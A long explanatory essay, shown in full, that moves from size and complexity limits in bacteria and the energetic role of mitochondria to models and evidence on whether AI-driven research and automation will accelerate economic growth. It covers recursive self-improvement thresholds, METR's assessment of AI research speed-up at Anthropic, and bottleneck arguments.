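Larger bacteria tend to grow faster, so they need more ribosomes for their size, and eventually the ribosomes no longer fit in the cell. *The selfish ribosome* calls this the "ribosome catastrophe" and says it probably sets the size limit of bacteria. Small improvements can raise the limit but not remove it. In one example, ribosomes that worked twice as fast would cut the shortest possible doubling time to 2.9 minutes.

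The ceiling applies only if larger cells keep growing faster. *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (Lynch and Marinov, 2017) reports that division time in bacteria falls as the 0.17 power of cell volume, with a standard error of 0.11 on the exponent. At that rate, a bacterium that doubles every 20 minutes would have to become roughly 1,500 times as large to reach the 5.8-minute limit. If the exponent were 0.28, one standard error higher, it would have to become only about 80 times as large, so the size at which bacteria would reach the limit is very uncertain.

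In most groups of eukaryotes, larger cells divide more slowly, which keeps them further from the ribosome limit. A bacterium could do the same. Some giant bacteria take a week or two to divide, though most of their volume is inactive. The limit therefore applies to large bacteria that grow quickly, and bacteria could avoid it without becoming eukaryotes.

### Longer genes without longer proteins

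Muro and colleagues propose a different ceiling, on the length of proteins. They compared average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species. Three letters of DNA specify one amino acid, and in bacteria almost the whole gene codes for protein, so longer genes mean longer proteins. In species whose genes average more than about 1,500 letters, proteins still average around 500 amino acids, and the extra length is nearly all non-coding DNA. Human genes average about 68,000 letters, so by this rule about 98% of their length is non-coding.

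Their explanation is that the number of possible proteins rises so fast with length that evolution could no longer find useful longer ones. Non-coding DNA offered another route to complexity, because it helps a cell splice one gene in several ways to make several proteins. In their model, the average gene was 554 letters long 3.6 billion years ago, and this length doubled about every 690 million years. It reached 1,500 letters around 2.6 billion years ago, close to the estimated origin of eukaryotes.

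Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Muro and colleagues divide the time evolution took to reach each gene length by that length, and treat the peak near 1,500 letters as the point where the search was hardest. But for anything that grows exponentially, including a savings account, time divided by size peaks at 2.72 times the starting size. For genes that start at 554 letters, this is about 1,500 letters, so exponential growth alone would produce the peak, without any search.

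They also reconstruct the past from living species, a limitation they acknowledge. Modern bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans have, yet their genes are still short, so gene length can't have grown exponentially in every lineage. Individual proteins can also be long even where the average has plateaued. Zebrafish proteins average 538 amino acids with a standard deviation of 562, so many are far longer. If the theory is right, the transition changed the kind of material added to genes, while the genes kept growing smoothly.

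### Whether complex cells needed mitochondria

Mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of the energy in most eukaryotic cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. *The energetics of genome complexity* (Lane and Martin, 2010) argues that complex cells could not have evolved without mitochondria.

Copying DNA takes about 2% of a microbe's energy, they say, while making proteins takes about 75%. A bacterium with ten times as many genes would therefore need close to ten times as much energy. But bacteria produce energy at their outer membrane, so the supply rises with surface area while the demand for protein rises with volume. The table gives Lane and Martin's comparison with an average single-celled eukaryote, which has 20,000 genes and about 115 femtowatts of power for each. (A femtowatt is a millionth of a billionth of a watt.)

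| Bacterium | Power per gene, femtowatts | The eukaryote's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with 5,000 genes | 0.1 | 1,200 times |
| Same size, with 20,000 genes | 0.025 | 4,600 times |
| Enlarged to the eukaryote's size, with 20,000 genes | 0.0005 | 230,000 times |

The last figure, which they round to 200,000, depends on how many copies of its genome the giant bacterium carries. They scale the cell up to 50 times its original width, which gives it 2,500 times the surface area and 125,000 times the volume. If power rises with surface area and the cell needs only one copy of its genome, each gene has about 60 femtowatts, and the eukaryote's advantage is only about twofold. If the number of copies rises with volume, each copy gets a fiftieth of the original power, and the advantage reaches 230,000. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, a later statement of the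 argument, acknowledges that surface area alone would leave a gap of only about eightfold.

Giant bacteria carry many copies of their genome. *Epulopiscium fishelsoni*, which can be 0.6 millimetres long, has up to 600,000, spaced along its membrane. Lane and Martin argue that this is because some genes must stay close to the membrane to control energy production. Mitochondria kept only a few such genes. A typical mitochondrial genome has about 30,000 letters, about a 200th as many as an average bacterial genome, so a eukaryote can have a lot of energy-producing membrane without copying all its genes. To show that mitochondria were necessary, Lane and Martin also need to show that bacteria couldn't have separated these few genes from the rest on their own. Bacteria haven't become complex in four billion years, which suggests that they couldn't but doesn't prove it.

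Lynch and Marinov deny that mitochondria gave cells an energy boost. Their estimate of the energy needed to build a cell is

27·V^0.97 billion molecules of ATP

where V is volume in cubic micrometres and ATP is the molecule that cells use to carry energy. A cell 1,000 times as large costs about 800 times as much to build, and the data show no break between bacteria and eukaryotes. The enzymes that make ATP cover only about 1% of a bacterium's membrane on average, and the rest of the machinery for respiration covers about 5.5%, so there seems to be room for more. Mitochondria are also expensive. The direct cost of their membranes is about 5% of a cell's growth budget.

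The two sides partly measure different things. Lynch and Marinov compare energy per unit of volume, while Lane and Martin compare energy per gene. A larger cell has more energy available for each gene simply because it is larger, and Lynch and Marinov accept that an extra gene uses a smaller share of a eukaryote's energy. The central question is whether a cell without mitochondria could have become large enough to have this advantage.

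*The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes* (Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez, 2022) estimates how large a cell could grow without mitochondria. The area of membrane a cell needs for respiration rises almost in proportion to its volume, but its surface area rises only as volume to the power 2/3. A cell with ten times the volume must therefore devote about twice the share of its surface to respiration. The table gives the largest volume a cell without mitochondria could reach in the model.

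| Cell | Largest volume, cubic micrometres |
|---|---|
| Sphere that divides every hour and uses up to 8% of its surface for respiration | 1 |
| Same, but uses up to 18% | 10 |
| Same as the first, but flattened | 10 |
| Same as the first, but divides every 10 hours | 500 |
| All three changes together | over 100,000 |

Eukaryotic cells range in volume from about 1 to 100 million cubic micrometres. Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez think the first ones were between 1 and 1,000 cubic micrometres and could have survived without mitochondria. Some bacteria have 10,000 to 13,000 genes, more than the 6,400 or so in baker's yeast, which is a eukaryote. But without mitochondria, large cells that divide quickly would run short of membrane, so they conclude that the later diversification of eukaryotes depended on mitochondria. The review *Breath-giving cooperation* takes a similar position. It cites living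 eukaryotes that lost their mitochondria and survive with about 10,000 genes, although these inherited much of their complexity from ancestors that had mitochondria.

Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, replies that his critics made a basic error in calculating how much energy cells use. Lynch and Marinov counted 23.5 ATP for each amino acid a cell makes, whereas Martin puts the true figure for the bacterium *E. coli* at about 0.3. The higher figure includes the energy a cell could have gained by burning the ingredients instead. By that method, he says, *E. coli* would have to get 96 ATP from each molecule of glucose, but it can get at most about 27.

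This is a serious objection to Lynch and Marinov's estimates of how much energy individual genes and proteins require. It weakens their scaling with volume less, because they took that from measurements of how much food cells consume, and it does not affect their counts of enzymes on the membrane. Martin says the error also undermines Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez's model, but they state that they did not include forgone energy in the energy needed for growth.

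Martin also offers a new reason why mitochondria might have helped. If the host cell made all its own amino acids from simple chemicals, genes from its bacterial partner could have allowed it to take them in from outside instead. He estimates that this would have saved about 24 thousandths of a mole of ATP per gram of cells, more than the 19 thousandths needed to assemble all the cell's proteins. The host could have used the saved ATP to try out new proteins. He accepts that a host already living on the same food as its partner would have gained little.

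His own comparison weakens the case that the transition was necessary. The ancestors of today's salt-loving archaea, another group of simple cells, seem to have made a similar switch after acquiring many bacterial genes, but they never gained mitochondria or became complex. The energy saving therefore didn't require mitochondria and wasn't enough to produce complex cells.

On present evidence, the first eukaryotes may not have needed mitochondria, but the larger and faster-growing ones probably did. Lane and Martin's estimate of a 200,000-fold advantage is a poor measure of that need, because nearly all of the advantage depends on assumptions about a hypothetical giant bacterium.

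### Life below the ceiling

Even if only cells with mitochondria could have given rise to whales and trees, life itself did not need the transition to such cells. Bacteria have stayed small for most of the planet's history, and Lynch and Marinov point out that bacteria and archaea still outnumber eukaryotes and have most of life's chemical variety. New levels of organisation have mostly existed alongside the old ones rather than replacing them.

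This is very different from West's account of cities, in which a city that misses its next reset collapses. A bacterium that reaches its maximum size can divide, and the number of bacteria can keep rising as long as there is food, without any increase in the size or complexity of each cell. Living things therefore probably needed new kinds of organisation to raise their maximum size, but they did not need them to increase in number.

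A transition can also be necessary for greater complexity and still not happen. Complex multicellular organisms evolved at least six times among eukaryotes, according to Lane and Martin, but eukaryotes themselves evolved only once, which they take as a sign of a high barrier. If they are right, life on Earth could easily have remained microbial. The single origin might instead mean that the first eukaryotes occupied the available niches, or that other attempts died out and left no descendants. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) argue in *The Cosmic Zoo* that most key innovations would occur readily once life had begun, given enough time and suitable habitats. With only one planet to study, biologists can't tell how likely the origin of eukaryotes was.

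## The case that AI starts a faster phase of growth

Since the 1960s, higher incomes have not led to more births, which broke the old link between output and the number of researchers. Artificial intelligence (AI) could restore that link. If machines can do research, a richer economy can build more researchers, just as it builds more factories, and their discoveries make it richer still. Raising and educating a scientist takes about 25 years, but a company can run another copy of a trained AI model as soon as it has the chips.

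Machine labour could also grow much faster than any human population. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power rises 2.5-fold, and better software cuts the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten a year. If AI systems did 1% as much research as people this year and their output grew at that pace, they would do as much as people in two years and ten times as much in three, so steady growth would seem like a sudden change.

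But ideas also get harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that growth explodes only if AI's self-improvement outweighs these diminishing returns.

### The condition for acceleration

Jones's equation for human research, dA/dt = A^φ·L^λ, works for machines too. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, then

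L = C·A

because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord goes through this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and points out that it describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. AI systems could also become more intelligent, so he treats the result as something of a lower bound.

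The same condition can be written as λ/(1−φ) > 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If it is above 1, doubling the AI workforce eventually improves software enough to more than double the workforce again.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown. It assumes that research effort, counting both staff and computing power, has roughly tripled every year. If efficiency also tripled every year, the return is 1. The table applies the same method, with λ = 1, to the paper's other estimates. It also shows what would follow if AI took over all the research and the first doubling took six months.

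| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 3.3 times as long as the last | 31,000 years |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.83 | 15% longer | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | the same time | 5 years |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 8% less time | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 30% less time | 1.6 years |

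The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they can't show whether software research would accelerate. They differ partly because the 3.5-fold and 10-fold figures cover all the work that goes into a model, while the others cover only its initial training.

In the first two rows, growth slows even though machines do all the research. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't follow from machines being able to design better machines, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one.

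### Software, chips and the whole economy

The condition is strictest when AI improves only its own software. If AI also designs better chips, the returns to the two kinds of research add up, because both let a company run more AI researchers. Suppose doubling research effort eventually leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Neither is enough alone, but together they come to 1.2, and growth accelerates.

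Research on chips has had a very high return. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 1−φ = 0.2 implies that each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of transistor density. But the feedback loop in which AI improves chips is much slower than the loops for software and training. According to Ord, AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds and improve a model's training in months, but a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

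Reinvestment adds another loop. If machines can do every job, twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Output then grows exponentially even without new ideas, and any steady improvement in technology makes it accelerate. In practice, some inputs can't be multiplied in this way. Growth then accelerates if

λ > (1−φ) × the share of income that goes to inputs in fixed supply

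This is the condition from Kremer's model, with machines in place of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) derive a condition of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The next table applies it with λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy.

| What AI can expand | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1/3 is below 1 | growth slows |
| Software and chip design | 1/3 + 1/3 is below 1 | growth slows |
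| Whole economy, with people and land earning two-thirds of income | 1 is below 3 × 2/3 | growth slows |
| Whole economy, with people and land earning one-tenth | 1 is above 3 × 1/10 | growth accelerates |

The same difficulty in finding ideas can therefore stop a software explosion but not an economic one. The whole economy crosses the threshold when the share of people and land falls below a third. Automation could lower that share gradually and still produce a real change in how the economy grows.

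Even then, growth could accelerate slowly. If machines did everything and no input were fixed, 1−φ = 3 would make the growth rate proportional to the fifth root of output (B = 0.2). An economy growing at 10% a year would take 25 years to reach 20% annual growth, by which time it would be 32 times as large.

Economists usually call growth explosive if it exceeds 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years, still far slower than Hanson's forecast of doublings in weeks. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found explosive growth plausible this century. He relies on the argument above, that standard growth models produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour.

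*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) distinguishes three possible sources of explosive growth. AI workers can be built, which restores increasing returns to scale. Their number can grow very quickly, and automating many jobs within a short period raises output a great deal. The gain from automation happens only once. If it raised output tenfold over a decade, growth would average 26% a year and then fall back, unless one of the other sources sustained it. The paper considers nine objections, including regulation and physical limits on production, and judges most unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth.

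### The time between generations

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help design its successor until its own training is finished. Ord calls the time between one system and its successor the generation time. Bellina and colleagues had already shown that a fixed generation time rules out a singularity, and Ord works out what happens when the generation time gets shorter.

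Suppose an AI system starts at size 1, and every 12 months a new generation adds the square of the current size. Its size is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. It grows much faster than exponentially, but its size is always finite.

Shorter generations have a much stronger effect. Suppose instead that each generation only doubles the system's size, but takes half as long as the one before. The generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into two years. The table compares these cases with one in which a generation cannot take less than a month.

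| Months from the start | 12-month generations with growing gains | Generation time halves every time | Generation time halves, but not below one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 6 | infinite | 32 |
| 36 | 42 | – | 131,072 |
| 48 | 1,806 | – | 537 million |

Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the system to grow without limit. The gains needn't increase, since adding 1 in every generation would be enough if the generations got shorter quickly enough. He thinks generation times almost certainly can't fall to zero, because training runs and experiments take some minimum time. So if the feedback is strong, he expects by default that growth will be faster than exponential but never reach a singularity.

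In the scenario Ord finds plausible, progress starts at the pace set by human researchers and speeds up as AI shortens each generation. It then settles at a faster exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. This looks like one of Hanson's changes of growth mode, but with a cause, which his equation doesn't include. For a few years, it could also look like hyperbolic growth. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, a forecaster using Roodman's equation would expect a singularity, but growth that kept rising by ten percentage points a month would never reach one.

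The change could be large even without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### What AI companies report

Most of the evidence on whether this loop has started comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the measure isn't independent even of the systems it describes.

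Other company figures have risen just as steeply. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before an early version of its coding tool came out. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth in late August. These figures measure how much people use AI, so they would rise even if the extra code and experiments added little to progress.

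Staff estimates come closer to measuring output, but they are subjective. In informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with a weaker model, they had reported about half that gain.

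Making researchers more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic's researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double, according to a guess in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If the same relationship held at higher levels, a 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress about four times as fast.

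### An outside check

The best outside evidence shows a smaller change. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured by the company's index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

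METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the speed-up. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI but warned that this figure was uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant.

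Anthropic's threshold for concern is AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company didn't believe it had reached this threshold. METR's later result doesn't clearly contradict that. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's range, AI alone would have made it 2.6 times as fast, which is above the threshold.

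Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

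AI progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could invent this technique without help from AI.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubling of pace is different from an acceleration that keeps itself going. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stayed the same. They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

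return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency

The product must be above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score. They put the return to research at 1 and the last factor at about 6.5, so one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

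To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no clear benefit and that newer ones made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. That gain works out to about 9% a point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect each point to matter more as models improve.

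Their equations also show what a weaker loop can do. If the strength of the loop is x, and x is below 1, it eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

1/(1−x)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 makes progress twice as fast, one with 0.8 five times as fast, and one with 0.9 ten times as fast. By METR's figures, AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would need a strength of only about 0.4. That is consistent with a loop well below the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a stronger one, because the full effect takes time to build up and METR observed only about a year of faster progress.

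A loop below the threshold multiplies growth that comes from elsewhere. Anthropic and its competitors have been roughly tripling their staff and chips each year. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would double the progress that comes from this expansion, so progress would slow down if the expansion stopped. Above the threshold, progress would speed up even without further expansion.

Outsiders can't easily tell which side of the threshold a company is on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. In its model, the loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid even when the loop is not self-amplifying.

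In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind the calculation call the numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result also depends heavily on the return to research. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training a model needs two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing power to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. There may be many apples within the robot's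 reach, but it helps less once it has picked them.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less cautious in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He says a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR itself found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. But a single change in pace at one company isn't enough to tell whether progress has moved to a faster steady rate or will keep accelerating. A second, similar increase with no extra growth in staff or chips would be much stronger evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

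### From faster AI to a faster economy

Faster progress in AI doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve software, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at writing efficient training code while improving slowly at jobs where success is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones.

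Some measures of AI could become infinite without much effect on the economy. METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Ord points out that this length would become infinite if a system never failed at the kinds of task tested, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

Money connects AI research to the rest of the economy. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops can help push the total above the threshold when software research alone falls short. They think the loop already operates within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors currently pay for much of the expansion, and they could stop if the expected profits don't arrive.

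As Hanson's account suggests, a new growth mode would hardly show in economic statistics at first. An AI sector that started at 0.5% of the economy and tripled every year would add about one percentage point to growth in the first year, three in the second and nine in the third, though most fast-growing sectors slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year and well within what an ordinary new technology could do.

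## The case that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology

AI could matter as much as electricity and still leave economic growth close to its historical rate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change much more slowly than software. Crawford's account of the slow replacement of farm horses fits this expectation, although he thinks a faster age may follow.

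### As important as electricity

According to Jones in *AI and Our Economic Future*, US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity and computers both spread during that time. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy disagree about whether AI will break this pattern. Clancy thinks AI will probably raise growth without making it explosive.

New technologies may have kept growth steady by replacing older sources of growth as these faded, and AI could do the same. US income per person grew about 2% a year after 1950. In Jones's earlier breakdown, 1.2 percentage points of that came from rising education and a growing share of people in research. If both stopped contributing and AI added 1.2 points instead, the growth rate wouldn't change, even though AI would account for more than half of it.

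A break like the one around 1930 would be easier to see. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) applies Philippon's additive model to AI and predicts a larger yearly increment to TFP. Suppose TFP is growing at 1% a year and AI triples the increment, which is roughly what happened between the 1930s and 1950. Growth jumps to 3%, then falls to 1.5% over the 33 years it takes TFP to double. According to the essay, growth could speed up dramatically for a time but probably could not stay at 30% a year.

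### Does AI meet the criteria?

A general-purpose technology has to spread widely, keep improving and lead its users to further inventions. AI is spreading quickly. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use it by about 2031. By comparison, electric motors took roughly 20 years to become the main source of power in American factories. This comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is, though, because a firm can use AI for only a small part of its work.

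Improvement is the easiest criterion to confirm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers through three generations of AI tools. The first suggests code as the developer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third completes whole tasks alone. The first generation raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes to a program) by 40%. Adding the second brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%.

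Evidence that AI leads to further inventions is thinner. One example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists use as a new research tool. AI has also helped people produce many more apps, but Demirer and colleagues find no increase in total use of new apps. Inventions that build on a new technology can be slow to arrive, as factories designed around electric motors took decades to appear.

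AI is therefore probably a general-purpose technology, but that alone is little reason to expect growth to change, because most general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century produced no visible change in the growth rate. Economists usually cite bottlenecks to explain why AI might not change it either.

### Why one slow task matters

A bottleneck is a task or input that limits output however much the others improve. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can make up for less of one thing with more of another. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. If it is below 1, output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of one input.

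Suppose an economy consists of office work and physical work. The two are equally important, half the workers do each, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a is the amount of office work and b the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. AI then takes over all the office work. The table shows total output if the former office workers do nothing else, and if they all move to physical work.

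| Office work done by AI, compared with before | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

With unlimited office work, 1/a falls to zero and output is 2b. If the office workers don't move to physical work, b is still 1 and output doubles. If they do, b doubles and output quadruples. Output stays finite in both cases because people still do all the physical work.

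*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, gives a similar example in which AI makes people 100 times as fast at writing but no faster at constructing buildings. The economy might only double. Buildings would become expensive compared with writing and take up a larger share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. It helps explain why televisions have become cheap while health care and education have become expensive.

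A task can remain a bottleneck even when machines can do it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a barista in Washington earns about $17 an hour, although machines can already pour coffee. Customers pay for a human server because they can afford one. If people spend much of their extra income on human company, care or performance, some work with slow productivity growth will remain because customers prefer people to do it.

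### Evidence from earlier automation

Economists still have to estimate how easily some tasks can replace others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3 and support a low figure with the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper, because firms would have shifted more of their spending to it.

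With this elasticity, even extreme automation has modest effects on output if nothing else changes. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and making it unlimited would raise total output by less than 1%. Office and other mental work might account for a third, and making all of it unlimited would raise total output by just under a fifth.

Those figures are for a case in which workers do not move to other kinds of work. Suppose physical labour and capital each earn another third of income. If everyone freed from mental work moved to physical work and did it equally well, output would rise by nearly half instead. Once AI had become very good, retraining would therefore matter more than most further improvement in AI.

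Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much work machines have already taken over. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the main tasks in several industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. For private business as a whole, the machines' share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Growth stayed roughly steady over that period, so handing more tasks to machines doesn't automatically speed it up.

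Jones and Tonetti conclude that earlier growth came mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would not have happened. This figure depends on a shaky measurement, which they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated pace, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

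### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future using a model with a feedback loop, in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two rates of improvement, one taken from private business as a whole and the other from the computer industry.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
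|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do everything | explosive growth, but not within 75 years | infinite income by about 2060 |
| If people always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |

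In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed at its initial rate, so AI would look like an ordinary technology for decades.

The same model predicts something far less ordinary in the long run. If machines take over an ever larger share of tasks but never quite all of them, growth settles at

Φ·n / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly output feeds back into itself. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for private business is Φ = 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, growth eventually reaches 19% a year. With Φ at 0.8 it would reach only 4%, and at 1 or above it would never settle. Their data can't fix Φ that precisely. The model therefore gives a reason to expect slow change this century but none to expect growth to stay near 2% for ever.

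Critics dispute how quickly AI would raise growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

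### When the last bottleneck goes

In the debate, Clancy uses a simple model of invention from Aghion, Jones and Jones. Inventors must complete many tasks and can't skip any. Each year every task takes 1% more hours, because new ideas get harder to find. Each year machines also take over 1% of the tasks, which frees 1% of the inventors to help with the rest. The two changes cancel, and growth stays at 2% a year. Growth accelerates only if machines take over tasks faster, or if they eventually do all of them.

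Clancy's opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, replies that bottlenecks delay growth but don't prevent it. Firms have the most to gain from automating the bottlenecks, so they will direct their research there. Once machines can do the last essential tasks, the productivity gains those tasks were holding back will all arrive at once. He also thinks output could rise by a factor of 10 to 100 even if a quarter of all tasks were never automated.

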